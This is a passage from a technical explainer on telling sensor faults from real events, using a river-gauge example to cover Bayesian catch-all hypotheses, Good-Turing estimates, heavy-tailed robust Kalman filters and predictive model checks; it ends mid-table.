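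The calculation should include model error as a separate explanation. Suppose the model ignores a sluice that someone opens in 1 hour out of 1,000, and 1 release in 100,000 puts the river in the band around 6.0 m, with a smooth rise in half of those cases. Multiplying all the factors for each explanation gives 50 billionths for the fault, 8.3 for the novel event and 5 for the sluice. The probabilities are then 79%, 13% and 8%. The water really is high under the last two explanations, so there is a 21% chance that the level is real. The odds of a fault against a novel event remain 6 to 1, because adding a third explanation does not change their ratio.

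### Fault rates from maintenance records

The prior of a fault is the easiest number to find. A network of 100 gauges runs for about 876,000 hours a year, so if technicians record 438 faults in a year, the rate is 5 in 10,000 hours. Engineers usually express this as a mean time between failures, here 2,000 hours or about twelve weeks. Smyth and Mellstrom (1993), in *Failure Monitoring in Dynamic Systems*, used the same figure to set up a monitor for the antennas with which NASA tracks spacecraft. In their model, the probability that a working system still works one time step later is

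1 − (time step / mean time between failures)

Their monitor used steps of four seconds. They set this probability to 0.99998, which corresponds to a failure about every two days.

The rate at which faults begin differs from the share of time a gauge spends broken. If technicians notice every fault at once and repair it in three days, a gauge that fails every twelve weeks is broken about 3.5% of the time. The right prior for a gauge whose reading matched its model an hour ago is the chance that a fault has begun since then, but for a gauge that nobody has checked for a month, it is closer to 3.5%.

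Maintenance records also omit some faults, because technicians record only those they notice, and a float that jams at an ordinary level may go unnoticed for weeks. Some entries may be wrong because someone dismissed a real flood as a bad reading and replaced a working sensor. The yearly average can also understate the fault rate during a storm, when lightning, debris and power cuts make faults more common. If the fault rate during storms is ten times the average, the odds of 6 to 1 for a fault become 60 to 1. But storms also make unusual floods more common, so a designer who adjusts only one of the two priors will bias the result.

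### Likelihoods from fault signatures

The uniform distribution from 0 to 10 m describes a broken gauge only crudely, because real faults leave patterns in the readings, known as fault signatures. *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Jombo, Zhang and Lu, 2024) lists nine, four of which matter most for the river gauge.

| Signature | What the readings do | Smooth climb from 2.0 to 6.0 m in forty minutes? |
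|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Stay at one value | No |
| Offset | Stay a constant amount too high or too low | No, if the offset appears suddenly |
| Erratic | Fluctuate far more than usual | Very unlikely |
| Drifting | Move gradually away from the true value | Yes, if the drift is fast enough |

The other five include spikes, jumps beyond the maximum, and saturation, in which the sensor reaches the end of its range.

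The chance that a fault produces a smooth rise is an average over these types, weighted by how common each one is among the faults that end near 6.0 m. If one in ten of those faults is a drift, one in ten of those drifts takes about forty minutes, and the other types never produce a smooth rise, the chance is 1 in 100, the figure in the river example. A technician with a good fault log could check both fractions.

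Suppose instead that the log shows this model of gauge often drifts when its electronics overheat, and that a faulty reading near 6.0 m follows a smooth rise one time in four. The rise is then only twice as likely under a real event as under a fault, and the odds for a fault fall from 300 to 1 to 150 to 1. Klymenko's single-sensor rule usually misclassified drift as a change in the process, so a designer should take the most care in estimating how often a fault produces a smooth rise.

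The other half of the ratio, the probability of a smooth rise given a real event, depends on the kind of event. Water backing up behind a landslide rises smoothly. If a debris dam collapses upstream, the river may rise several metres almost at once, which looks more like a fault. A monitor that treats every jump as a gauge fault would therefore miss some of the most dangerous floods.

Jombo and colleagues consider distinguishing sensor faults from machine faults the most significant challenge in their field. They recommend combining signatures with redundant sensors, contextual information and expert judgment.

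### Almost no data for novel events

By definition, the training data contain no examples of a novel event, but their absence is only weak evidence about how rare such events are. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each hour, a year of readings has a 42% chance of containing none. If the hourly chance is one in a million, that figure is 99%. A year without an event is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely at the lower rate, although the two rates lead to opposite conclusions about whether the sensor is faulty or the event is real.

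A longer record helps, up to a point. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of ten years without an event would be only about 1 in 6,400. But at the break-even rate of one event every 19 years, the chance would be 59%, so a decade of data can't establish whether the river's rate is above or below break-even.

Other valleys may offer better evidence. If hydrologists have fifty years of records from 200 similar rivers, they have 10,000 river-years in which to count landslides that dammed a channel. They have to decide which rivers are similar enough to include, and this choice can change the estimate by more than the statistical error does. The rate also depends on current conditions. A rate of 1 in 10,000 hours, or about one event every fourteen months, is far too high for most rivers in an ordinary year, but it could be too low for the first day after an earthquake in a steep valley.

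The likelihood of the reading under a novel event is also largely a guess. In the river example, levels during such an event are spread evenly from 4 to 10 m. If only a tenth of these events exceed 5 m, and those are spread evenly from 5 to 10 m, the chance of landing in the band around 6.0 m falls from 1 in 60 to 1 in 500. The odds in favor of a fault after the smooth rise are then 50 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. Statisticians face the same problem of describing rare extremes when they use heavy-tailed distributions for ordinary floods.

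### The Good-Turing estimate

Although past data can't show how often any particular unseen thing happens, they can give a rough idea of how often something unseen happens. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases

Suppose engineers have confirmed the cause of all 40 alarms that one gauge raised in 20,000 hours.

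| Cause | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Sluice release | 20 |
| Weed growth | 9 |
| Jammed float | 5 |
| Cable interference | 4 |
| Lightning strike | 1 |
| Ice jam | 1 |

Two causes, the lightning strike and the ice jam, each occur only once among the 40 alarms in the log, so the estimated chance that the next alarm has a new kind of cause is 2/40, or 5%. This is because if we removed each alarm in turn and looked for its cause among the other 39, only these two causes would be missing.

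With one alarm every 500 hours, a new kind of cause should appear about once in 10,000 hours. That equals the larger prior in the river example, which favoured a real event, but using it there directly would be wrong because it also counts new kinds of sensor fault and events too small to lift the river above 4 m. The estimate doesn't show how the total is divided between sensor faults, small events and larger ones.

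The method assumes that the next alarm comes from the same mixture of causes as the past ones. If there is a new bridge upstream, the old log may understate the chance of a new cause. The method also assumes that engineers diagnosed each alarm correctly and used sensible categories. If they had split cable interference into four electrical problems, six causes would have occurred once and the estimate would have been 15%. The estimate is also unstable when the log is small. One more lightning strike would leave a single cause seen once among 41 alarms, and the estimate would fall to 2.4%.

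### Smyth's unknown class

A classifier that knows only "normal" and a few types of fault has to assign every reading to one of them. In 1993 Smyth, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, proposed adding one more class for all other states. The unknown class gets its own prior and its own probability density, which describes what readings to expect if something unlisted has happened. Bayes' rule then gives

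P(unknown | reading) = p(reading | unknown) × P(unknown) / [p(reading | unknown) × P(unknown) + p(reading | known) × P(known)]

A separate classifier divides the remaining probability among the known classes. Smyth combined the two because classifiers that learn only the boundaries between classes were better at telling known faults apart but could not recognise new ones.

The hard part is choosing the density for the unknown class. Smyth and Mellstrom made it flat over the range of values that seemed physically possible. For example, the standard deviation of the signal from an antenna's motor-current sensor was about 20 millivolts in normal operation. They judged from experience that no fault would push it above 1 volt, so they spread the density evenly from 0 to 1 volt.

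Suppose that in normal operation this measurement follows a normal distribution with a mean of 20 millivolts and a standard deviation of 2, and that the unknown class has a prior of 1 in 1,000. A measurement of 28 millivolts then gives a 1.5% probability that the state is unknown. The probability rises to 57% at 30 millivolts and 99.7% at 32. The method therefore produces an effective alarm limit about five standard deviations above the mean, although nobody chose that limit directly.

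If the designer allows values up to 10 volts, the flat density falls to a tenth of its previous value, and the probability at 30 millivolts drops from 57% to 12%. Neither the measurement nor what is known about the antenna has changed. Smyth and Mellstrom acknowledged that moving the bounds trades missed faults against false alarms and that the choice can never be purely objective. In his own paper, Smyth calls choosing a density for data of unknown origin "basically ill-posed".

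The method worked well in a trial on a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, California. Smyth trained it to recognise normal operation and three faults: a failed tachometer, a noisy tachometer and a short circuit in an amplifier. During an hour of live monitoring, the team introduced two of these faults for fifteen minutes each. Between the eighth and tenth minutes, when the antenna was supposed to be operating normally, the monitor put the data in the unknown class. The team examined the original sensor data and found large disturbances of unknown origin. A version without the unknown class also detected a problem but labelled it as one of the three known faults.

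Smyth also left various known faults out of the training data, then tested the monitor on them, and it classified them as unknown every time. These faults were easy to distinguish from normal operation, and the paper gives no detection rates for subtler ones.

The river gauge shows the method's main limitation. Smyth suggests making the unknown class at least as likely as any known fault, which gives it a prior of at least 5 in 10,000. If its prior is exactly that and its density is flat from 0 to 10 m, it has the same prior and density as "sensor fault", so no level the gauge could report would change the odds between them. An unknown class is useful when the known explanations make sharp predictions, as they did for the antenna, but "sensor fault" treats every level from 0 to 10 m as equally likely.

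### Gorinevsky's fault isolation

Gorinevsky (2015), in *Fault Isolation in Data Driven Multivariate Process Monitoring*, avoids having to say what an unknown fault would look like. The method applies to a system with several sensors, in which each listed fault shifts the residuals in a known direction by an unknown amount. It first tests whether the residuals are abnormal, using the squared distance d² described earlier. If they are, it tries each fault in turn and computes how much of the distance remains after subtracting that fault's best-fitting effect:

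remaining distance² = smallest value of (r − z h)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − z h) over all z

Here r is the list of residuals, S is their covariance, h is the direction of the fault and z is its size. The system keeps a fault on a list of candidates, which Gorinevsky calls the ambiguity group, if the fault's remaining distance is below a limit. If no fault meets this condition, the system reports an unknown fault.

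Suppose a pumping station has a flow meter and a pressure meter with independent errors, and we measure each residual in standard deviations. If the flow residual is 6 and the pressure residual is 0.5, the squared distance d² is 36.25, above the 5% limit of 6.0. A flow-meter fault could account for all of the flow residual, leaving a d² of 0.25, which is below the limit of 3.8 for a remaining distance. A pressure-meter fault would leave 36, so we remove it from the list of candidate faults. If both residuals are 5, either fault alone would leave 25, so we remove both.

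The method can also put a real event in the wrong category. If a new kind of blockage changed the flow but hardly affected the pressure, the method would list a flow-meter fault as the only candidate. It classifies an event as unknown only if the event moves the sensor readings in a direction that no listed fault does.

The method also allows for model error caused by limited training data. It divides the squared distance, d², by a number that grows as the model's inputs move away from the training data. For a model with one input and 200 training examples, an input ten times its typical size would reduce a d² of 400 to 267. With 10,000 examples, it would reduce it only to 396. This correction assumes that the true relation is a straight line. If the river behaves differently once it overflows its banks, readings taken below that level will not reveal the error, however many there are.

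Gorinevsky tested the method on a simulated jet engine with three inputs and eleven outputs. For large faults in the measured nozzle area, the standard approach, which ignores uncertainty in the learned model, omitted the true fault from its list of candidate faults 89% of the time, compared with 4.5% for the new method. For most faults in the outputs, the two differed by about two percentage points. In a separate simulation of random systems, reporting a list worked much better than naming the single most likely fault. The single named fault was correct less than 92% of the time on average at every setting, while a list could almost always include the true fault, along with some false candidates.

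The method uses Bayes' rule, but Gorinevsky notes that how often faults happen is often unknown, so the method chooses the limits to give acceptable error rates and works backwards to the priors. In the jet-engine test, the limits imply a prior of about one half for each of fourteen faults, given that something is abnormal. These can't all be real fault probabilities, because the method assumes that only one fault happens at a time. The priors are settings for controlling errors, so an operator shouldn't read the results as the probability that a particular sensor has failed.

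### Does "something else" have a likelihood?

Smyth's unknown class is a *catch-all hypothesis*, the hypothesis that the true explanation is not on the list. The probabilities of all the hypotheses must add up to 1, so without a catch-all, the listed explanations share the whole probability even if they are all wrong.

The catch-all can cover situations that fit none of the usual categories. Suppose a maintenance crew is pumping water into the gauge's stilling well to flush silt out of its pipes. The float correctly measures the water level in the well as 6.0 m, while the river is at 2.0 m, as the model predicted. The mismatch doesn't come from a faulty instrument, a new event in the river or an error in the model.

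Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2014) transcribes an exchange, from a 1962 volume, about catch-all hypotheses. L. J. Savage, a leading Bayesian, argued that a list of hypotheses can always be completed by adding "something else". The statistician George Barnard objected by asking for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for every explanation, but nobody can give one for "something else" because it doesn't describe the penny.

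Savage agreed that this likelihood is vague but thought the approach workable if one can honestly say that "something else" is rather improbable. That condition is harder to meet than it seems when the reading is surprising. Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 1 in 10,000 for the hour, the whole of the Good-Turing estimate. That is about 1,600 times the combined products of prior and likelihood for the three listed explanations, which add up to only 63 billionths. Whether the catch-all outweighs them therefore depends on how likely the reading would be under it, which nobody knows.

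One reply is to bound this likelihood. An engineer might judge that unlisted causes would put the reading in the band around 6.0 m at most 5% of the time, and that at most half of those cases would involve a smooth rise. The likelihood is then between 0 and 2.5%. The probability of a fault is 79%, as before, at the lower end of that range and 2% at the upper end. If the engineer sees no reason for unlisted causes to favour any level, the upper bound on the likelihood falls to 0.5%, and the probability of a fault lies between 9% and 79%. These bounds still depend on judgment, but other people can inspect and dispute them.

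The system can also report the whole range instead of picking one number from it. Kyburg (2015), in *Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, describes this approach for priors. Someone choosing between two urns might be unwilling to say that each has a probability of one half, but willing to say that each has at least 0.2. Applying Bayes' rule to every prior that fits this constraint gives a range of results. For the river gauge, if a fault and a novel event are the only explanations considered, priors for the event from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 give it a posterior probability from 14% to 94%. That range is too wide to decide between the two explanations, but it shows the operator that the evidence is insufficient, which a report of "86% sensor fault" would hide.

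Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian in the exchange, preferred to compare only the listed explanations. On his view, a 79% probability of a fault assumes that the true cause is on the list. If somebody thinks of a new explanation later, the calculation can include it. This approach requires no likelihood for the catch-all, and the odds of 6 to 1 between a fault and a novel event remain valid.

Egon Pearson remarked that people know at the start that such probabilities are conditional, but forget it by the time they reach the answer. Barnard also pointed out that two conditional probabilities may not be comparable. If one station's monitor considers three explanations and another's considers twelve, a 79% probability of a fault doesn't mean the same thing at both. An operator who sends technicians to the stations with the highest percentages may partly be ranking them by how many explanations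 their monitors consider. The odds between two named explanations avoid this problem, but the operator can't tell from them whether the water is really high.

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that philosophers have exaggerated the difficulty. People can know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing what it contains. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, you may have good reason to think that it is neither a novel nor a collection of poems, even if you can't name another kind. Many ordinary hypotheses are also hard to assign probabilities to, so the difficulty isn't peculiar to the catch-all.

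This is a good reply to the claim that nothing can be said about the catch-all, and an alarm log is the sort of evidence it needs. The reply answers Barnard less well, because a log in which two of forty causes were new supports a rough prior for "something else" but doesn't show how often an unlisted cause would make this gauge climb to 6.0 m in forty minutes.

### Cromwell's rule

If an explanation has a prior probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Lindley therefore advised reserving probabilities of zero and one for what is logically impossible and logically certain, respectively. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland in a 1650 letter to consider that it might be mistaken.

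Designers usually break the rule by leaving possible causes off the monitor's list. A monitor that lists only "normal" and "sensor fault" gives any real flood of a new kind a probability of zero. It will classify the gauge as faulty however smoothly the water rises, and each further extreme reading will seem to confirm the fault. Good-Turing can also break the rule, because its estimate of the probability of a new cause is zero whenever every cause in the log has occurred at least twice.

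A likelihood of zero rules out a hypothesis just as a prior of zero does. The river example assumes that a novel event always lifts the river to between 4 and 10 m. If a landslide raised it to 3.5 m, the calculation would rule out a novel event. To avoid this, a designer could put 95% of the probability between 4 and 10 m and spread the other 5% from 0 to 4 m. For the reading of 6.0 m, this changes the odds only slightly, from 300 to 1 to 316 to 1.

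Smyth and Mellstrom deliberately broke this rule by giving the normal state a probability of zero whenever certain estimates from the antenna's motor current fell outside their theoretical bounds, even though noise could occasionally cause this in a healthy antenna. This did limited harm because their model allowed the antenna to return from a fault to normal at each four-second step, so the probability could recover with the next set of readings. In a monitor that treats the cause as fixed, the probability would stay at zero whatever the later readings were.

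The rule sets no minimum for a non-zero prior. A prior of one in a trillion satisfies it, but the system monitoring the river gauge would then need evidence a million times as strong to reach the same conclusion as with a prior of one in a million.

### When someone thinks of a new explanation

Suppose the operator calls the maintenance office and learns that crews sometimes flush the stilling well by pumping water into it, an explanation that wasn't on the monitor's list. Bayes' rule specifies how to update the probabilities of listed explanations when new evidence arrives, but not how to add a new explanation.

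A common proposal is to take the new explanation out of the catch-all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which becomes an explicit possible cause of patients' symptoms and shrinks the catch-all. In the river example, suppose crews flush the well for one hour in every 20,000, so flushing takes half of the catch-all's prior of 1 in 10,000. If flushing leaves the well in the band around 6.0 m 2% of the time, and half of those cases involve a smooth rise, multiplying flushing's prior by these two rates gives 500 billionths.

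| Explanation | Product (billionths) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | 50 | 79% | 9% |
| Novel event | 8.3 | 13% | 1.5% |
| Sluice release | 5 | 8% | 1% |
| Flushing the well | 500 | Not on the list | 89% |

These percentages assume that the cause is on the list, as Lindley recommended. The reading counts as evidence for flushing even though it arrived before anyone had thought of flushing, because its weight depends on how well each explanation predicts it. An explanation invented to fit the reading, such as "someone secretly added 4.0 m to every reading", can predict it perfectly, so the prior should come from something other than the reading, like the crew's diary.

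In this calculation, the odds of a fault against a novel event are 6 to 1 both before and after the discovery. Philosophers call the requirement to preserve such ratios Reverse Bayesianism. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe the general idea behind it as conservative change, which changes only the beliefs that the new information directly affects. They ask whether this idea applies to learning of new possibilities as well as to new evidence. According to de Canson, they are among several philosophers who reject the requirement, while others, including Richard Bradley, defend it.

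A new possibility may belong under an explanation already on the list. Suppose an engineer realises that a software update could make the gauge drift upwards, which is a new kind of sensor fault. If the engineer gives it a prior of its own and leaves the priors for the other kinds of fault unchanged, "sensor fault" as a whole becomes more likely relative to a novel event, and the ratio of 6 to 1 changes. If the engineer instead keeps the total for faults fixed, the probabilities of the older kinds must fall. The engineer therefore has to decide how the new possibility relates to the old ones before using reverse Bayesianism to determine which ratios to preserve.

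Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a similar lesson from counterexamples by Anna Mahtani and separates the process into two stages. A person first works out how the set of possibilities has changed and only then assigns probabilities to the new ones. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, concludes that rationality constrains responses to new possibilities much less than responses to new evidence. Two engineers could therefore add the same software problem to a monitor's list of possible explanations and get different probabilities of a sensor fault, without either making a mistake. If the monitor stores its priors, likelihoods and past readings as well as its verdicts, the engineers can at least find which number they disagree on.

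## How far an estimate should move towards a contradicting reading

A monitor that gives odds of 6 to 1 for a faulty gauge still has to estimate the river's height. It could keep the predicted 2.0 m, accept the gauge's 6.0 m or report a value in between. Bayes' rule can also determine this estimate, but the result depends mostly on how the designer modelled very large errors, for which there is the least data.

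### The normal compromise

Suppose a model expects a quantity θ to be 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the sensor's errors also have a standard deviation of 1. Both distributions are normal, and the sensor reads 6. For a quantity that can take any value, Bayes' rule is

p(θ | reading) ∝ p(θ) × f(reading − θ)

Here p(θ) is the prior distribution (the model's prediction with its margin of error), f is the probability density of the sensor's errors, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The result, called the posterior distribution, is normal with a centre of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Its 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 4.4. Before the reading, the model's prediction put the chance of a value of 3 or more at about 1 in 740, and the sensor reads 3 or more too high just as rarely, so the posterior is centred on a value that is unlikely under both the model's prediction and the sensor's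 error distribution.

The estimate compromises at 3 because the height of a normal curve at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/2). A single deviation of 6 divides the probability by e¹⁸, while two deviations of 3 together divide it by only e⁹, so 3 is about 8,000 times as probable as 0 or 6. The posterior is exactly as narrow as it would be if the sensor had read 0, because with normal distributions the reading changes the centre but not the width.

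For the river gauge, suppose the standard deviation of 0.2 m combines a model error of 0.16 m with sensor noise of 0.12 m. A Kalman filter would report a level of 4.56 m, give or take 0.19 m. The river is very unlikely to be at that level, because it is probably near 2.0 m if the gauge is broken and is near 6.0 m if the gauge works.

### Six readings, one of them wild

O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of work on such conflicts. Suppose a sensor takes six readings of the same quantity and gets 1.5, 2.6, 0.3, 0.9, 2.2 and 25.5. The first five average 1.5. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for the quantity runs from 4.7 to 6.3 and contains none of the six readings. If the errors are heavy-tailed, then as the sixth reading moves away from the others, the estimate follows it for a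 while and then returns to about 1.5.

The Student t distribution, the usual heavy-tailed substitute for the normal, shows why. It has a similar bell shape, but its tails shrink only as a power of the distance. A number ν, the degrees of freedom, sets how heavy they are, with smaller values giving heavier tails. If the errors follow this distribution with a scale of 1, the most probable value is a weighted average of the readings, with

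weight = (ν + 1) / (ν + r²)

where r is the distance between a reading and the estimate. For ν = 4, a reading at a distance of 1 has a weight of 1, and a reading at a distance of 24 has a weight of 0.009. The pull of a reading is its weight times its distance. It peaks at a distance of 2 and then declines.

| Sixth reading | Estimate with normal errors | Estimate with t errors (ν = 4) |
|---|---|---|
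| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 3.5 | 1.83 | 1.82 |
| 5.5 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| 10.5 | 3.00 | 1.64 |
| 25.5 | 5.50 | 1.56 |

This protection makes estimates less accurate when the data are clean. *Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global–local shrinkage priors* (2026) simulated shifting a single value in a data set by up to 30 standard deviations. As the shift grew, the normal model's estimation error rose from 0.38 to 0.66, while the heavy-tailed model's stayed near 0.47. The heavy-tailed model was therefore less accurate until the outlier was fairly large.

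### Which source gives way

Bruno de Finetti proposed heavy tails as a treatment for outliers in 1961. Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 helped to turn the idea into a formal theory. As the conflict between two sources grows without limit, the posterior comes to ignore the source with the heavier tail and to agree with the other one. For a heavy-tailed sensor error, the main condition is that for every fixed value of θ

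f(reading − θ) / f(reading) → 1 as the reading → ∞

If the prior's tail is also sufficiently lighter, then

p(θ | reading) → p(θ)

The condition means that a very distant reading is about equally improbable under every plausible value of θ, so it isn't evidence for one value over another. Normal errors don't meet the condition, because the ratio grows without limit for any θ above zero.

If the earlier example keeps its standard normal prior but the sensor's errors follow a Cauchy distribution (the t distribution with ν = 1), a reading of 6 moves the estimate from 0 to about 0.35 instead of 3. A reading of 60 moves it to about 0.03.

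Dawid pointed out that the same mathematics works in reverse, because the reading is the sum of the true quantity and the error, and the two terms can be swapped. With a Cauchy prior and normal errors, the estimate follows the sensor instead of the prior expectation, given the same readings. It is 5.65 for a reading of 6 and about 59.97 for a reading of 60.

Tails between these extremes limit a source's influence without removing it. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) compares three priors as an observation moves away from the prior's centre. A normal prior pulls the estimate back by a growing amount, while a Cauchy prior eventually stops pulling. A double-exponential prior has tails heavier than the normal's and lighter than the Cauchy's, and its pull levels off at a fixed amount.

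If both sources have equally heavy tails, the posterior keeps a peak near each. With Cauchy distributions for both and a reading of 6, the peaks are at 0.17 and 5.83, each 2.8 times as high as the valley at 3. Because the posterior is symmetrical around 3, a monitor that reports only its middle will give the same answer as the normal model and hide that there are two candidates.

### A choice of tails is a verdict in advance

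The river gauge example shows how much this choice matters. In the table, the model's and sensor's errors both follow t distributions, still with scales of 0.16 m and 0.12 m respectively. Only the degrees of freedom change.

| Sensor errors | Model errors | Probability that the river is near 2.0 m | Probability that it is near 6.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 3 | ν = 5 | 95% | 5% |
| ν = 4 | ν = 4 | 24% | 76% |
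| ν = 5 | ν = 3 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

Every row has the same reading and the same prediction. The gauge gets more weight in the middle row because the model's errors have the larger scale.

These small differences in ν imply very different beliefs about the gauge. With ν = 3, the gauge errs by 4.0 m or more about once in 17,000 readings, or once in two years if it reports hourly. With ν = 5, it does so about once in 250 years. Choosing ν therefore sets a fault rate, which engineers also estimate from maintenance logs to set the prior odds of a fault. A designer who picks ν from a software menu may not notice that the choice sets this rate.

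Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, assumes that the data can be trusted and so gives the prior heavy tails, though he acknowledges that this assumption is strong. Most monitoring software tends to distrust the reading instead. According to Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020), in *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter*, by far the largest class of robust Kalman filters guards against heavy-tailed measurement errors. Such a filter will treat readings from a sudden flood as measurement errors for as long as its model allows.

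### Keeping both answers open

Engineers distinguish an additive outlier, which spoils one measurement, from an innovative outlier, which changes the state of the process itself. In simulations reported in *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers* (2012), a filter built for innovative outliers followed real jumps almost at once, while the ordinary Kalman filter lagged behind. A filter built for additive outliers ignored spikes that distorted the ordinary filter's estimates. However, the first filter is vulnerable to spikes, and the second responds to real jumps even more slowly than the ordinary filter. *Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering at Work* (2010) explains that nobody can tell the two kinds of outlier apart immediately after a suspicious reading, so a filter that handles both has to accept a delay.

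Fisch and colleagues use the delay to track several explanations in parallel. For each new reading, their filter runs a Kalman update for each of three possibilities: nothing unusual happened, the measurement was bad, or the process jumped. It weights the results by how well they explain the data and keeps a limited number (twenty was enough). In a simulated series with a sudden jump, the filter at first gave roughly equal weight to a bad measurement and a real change, then correctly reported a change after the next reading.

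Fisch and colleagues deliberately set the scales of the two heavy-tailed distributions so that two anomalies that explain a reading equally well receive similar weight, apart from any difference in their prior probabilities. In their simulations, the filter matched the ordinary Kalman filter when there were no anomalies, and it beat the specialised filters even on the kind of outlier they were designed for. The filter takes longer to detect some changes, and in one series it needed about twenty readings to detect a change in trend.

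The next reading can distinguish a brief spike from a lasting change. But Klymenko's proof still applies, so one sensor's readings alone can't show whether a lasting change comes from the river or the gauge, and this filter would report a real jump in both cases.

### When the contradiction repeats

Heavy tails also protect an estimate less against repeated readings than against a single one. With the earlier standard normal prior and Cauchy errors, if the sensor repeatedly reads 6, the most probable value is 0.3 after one reading, 1.8 after four and 5.4 after six. The calculation treats the errors as independent, so six errors of the same size are less plausible than a wrong prediction.

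That reasoning is sound if the errors are independent. A gauge with a jammed float repeats the same error, so the sixth reading adds almost nothing to the first. Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, complained that statisticians paid too much attention to outliers and heavy tails and too little to other faults in their models, including serial dependence, in which successive errors are related. He wanted them to build models that represent reality better instead of adjusting the estimation method. For the jammed float, this would mean adding a persistent sensor bias to the model and estimating it.

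More data can make a monitor more confident in a wrong estimate when its model is wrong in a way the designer didn't foresee. Suppose a loose cable makes a gauge alternate between 2.0 m and 6.0 m, while the monitor assumes a constant level and normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. After 100 readings, it reports 4.00 m with a 95% margin of 4 cm. After 10,000 readings, the margin is 4 mm. The margin shrinks even though no reading was near 4 m, because it depends only on the assumed standard deviation and the number of readings.

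Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates (2026), in *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering*, describe this as a general property of Bayesian updating of a fixed quantity. Given enough data, the posterior narrows to the single best-fitting value whether or not the model is right. In the regression study with the moving outlier, more data also did not help the normal model when the true errors were heavy-tailed. Its error in estimating how the outputs vary together stayed near 3.3 as the sample grew from 60 to 480, while the heavy-tailed model's error fell from 3.35 to 0.63.

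### Predictive checks

Since the posterior can be narrow and wrong, a monitor needs another way to detect that its model has failed. Box proposed one in 1980, in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*. Before looking at the data, the monitor computes the distribution of data that the whole model predicts, including both the prior and the noise. It then checks how far out in that distribution the actual data fall.

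In the example with two standard normal distributions, the predicted reading has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. A reading of 6 is 4.2 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance of a reading at least that far from it is about 1 in 45,000. The residual test that triggered the river gauge alarm is this kind of check.

Many statisticians instead use a posterior predictive check, which tests whether the model, after fitting the data, could plausibly generate similar data again. This suits models with vague priors, whose predictions before fitting may be too broad to contradict. But the check uses the data twice, so a contradicting reading looks much less surprising because it has already moved the model towards itself. After the reading of 6, the model predicts a repeat reading near 3 with a standard deviation of 1.22, and the chance of one at least as far from 3 as 6 is about 1 in 70.

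The result also depends on which feature of the data the statistician checks. For the six readings with the outlier at 25.5, the statistician would find no problem by checking the average, because the normal model fits it exactly. Checking the largest reading would reveal the failure, because under the fitted model all six should lie within a few units of 5.5.

Statisticians disagree about where such checks belong. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013) that Bayesian updating happens inside a model and can only shift probability among the possibilities the model already contains. On their view, finding out that the whole model is inadequate is a separate activity, closer to trying to refute a theory. A check needs no rival model, so it avoids Barnard's question about the likelihood of "something else".

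Others want to keep the check within Bayesian reasoning. John Kruschke replied to Gelman and Shalizi that a discrepancy matters because it suggests a better model, and that analysts should state that model and compare it with the old one by Bayes' rule. In *Dealing with Duff Data*, Sivia similarly holds that the classical problem of outliers doesn't really exist for a Bayesian, because detecting an outlier indicates that the analysis model is inadequate.

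The two positions apply to a monitor at different moments. When the 6.0 m reading arrives, a check can raise the alarm even if the software has no model of a landslide or a loose cable to compare with its existing model. But the check doesn't give a new estimate of the level. Bayes' rule can produce one only after somebody supplies an alternative model. A monitor without an alternative should at least stop reporting 4.56 m with a margin of 19 cm.

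### Weakening the update

Some methods change the update so the estimate depends less on a model that may be wrong. The filter in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (2024) multiplies the logarithm of the reading's likelihood by a weight that depends on the gap between reading and prediction. One possible weight is 1/(1 + gap²/c²), where the designer chooses c. In the standard normal example with c = 2, a reading of 6 has a weight of 0.1. This is equivalent to multiplying the sensor's noise variance by ten, so the estimate moves to 0.55 instead of 3.

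An outlier-resistant filter also assumes that the sensor is wrong when a reading contradicts the model. Shen and colleagues point out that if every reading looked like an outlier, such a filter would ignore them all. They tested several filters on a simulated atmosphere with 60 variables whose governing equations sometimes changed without warning. Two of the outlier-resistant filters did worse than the ordinary filter because they kept rejecting valid readings after each change and were slow to adjust.

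The method of Shen and colleagues leaves open whether the sensor or the model has failed. Ordinary Bayesian updating scores each candidate value by how well it predicts the reading, then averages the logarithms of those scores. Shen and colleagues average the scores first and then take the logarithm. This favours a spread of values that predicts the reading well as a whole, even if no single value does. For the loose cable, the ideal estimate would put half the weight near 2.0 m and half near 6.0 m. The practical version of the filter allows only normal distributions, so it widens its estimate instead.

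The table applies their update to the standard normal example, with four consecutive readings of 6 and a true value modelled as constant. Each entry gives the estimate and its standard deviation.

| Readings of 6 so far | Ordinary Kalman filter | Filter of Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 ± 0.7 | 1.0 ± 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 ± 0.6 | 2.9 ± 2.4 |
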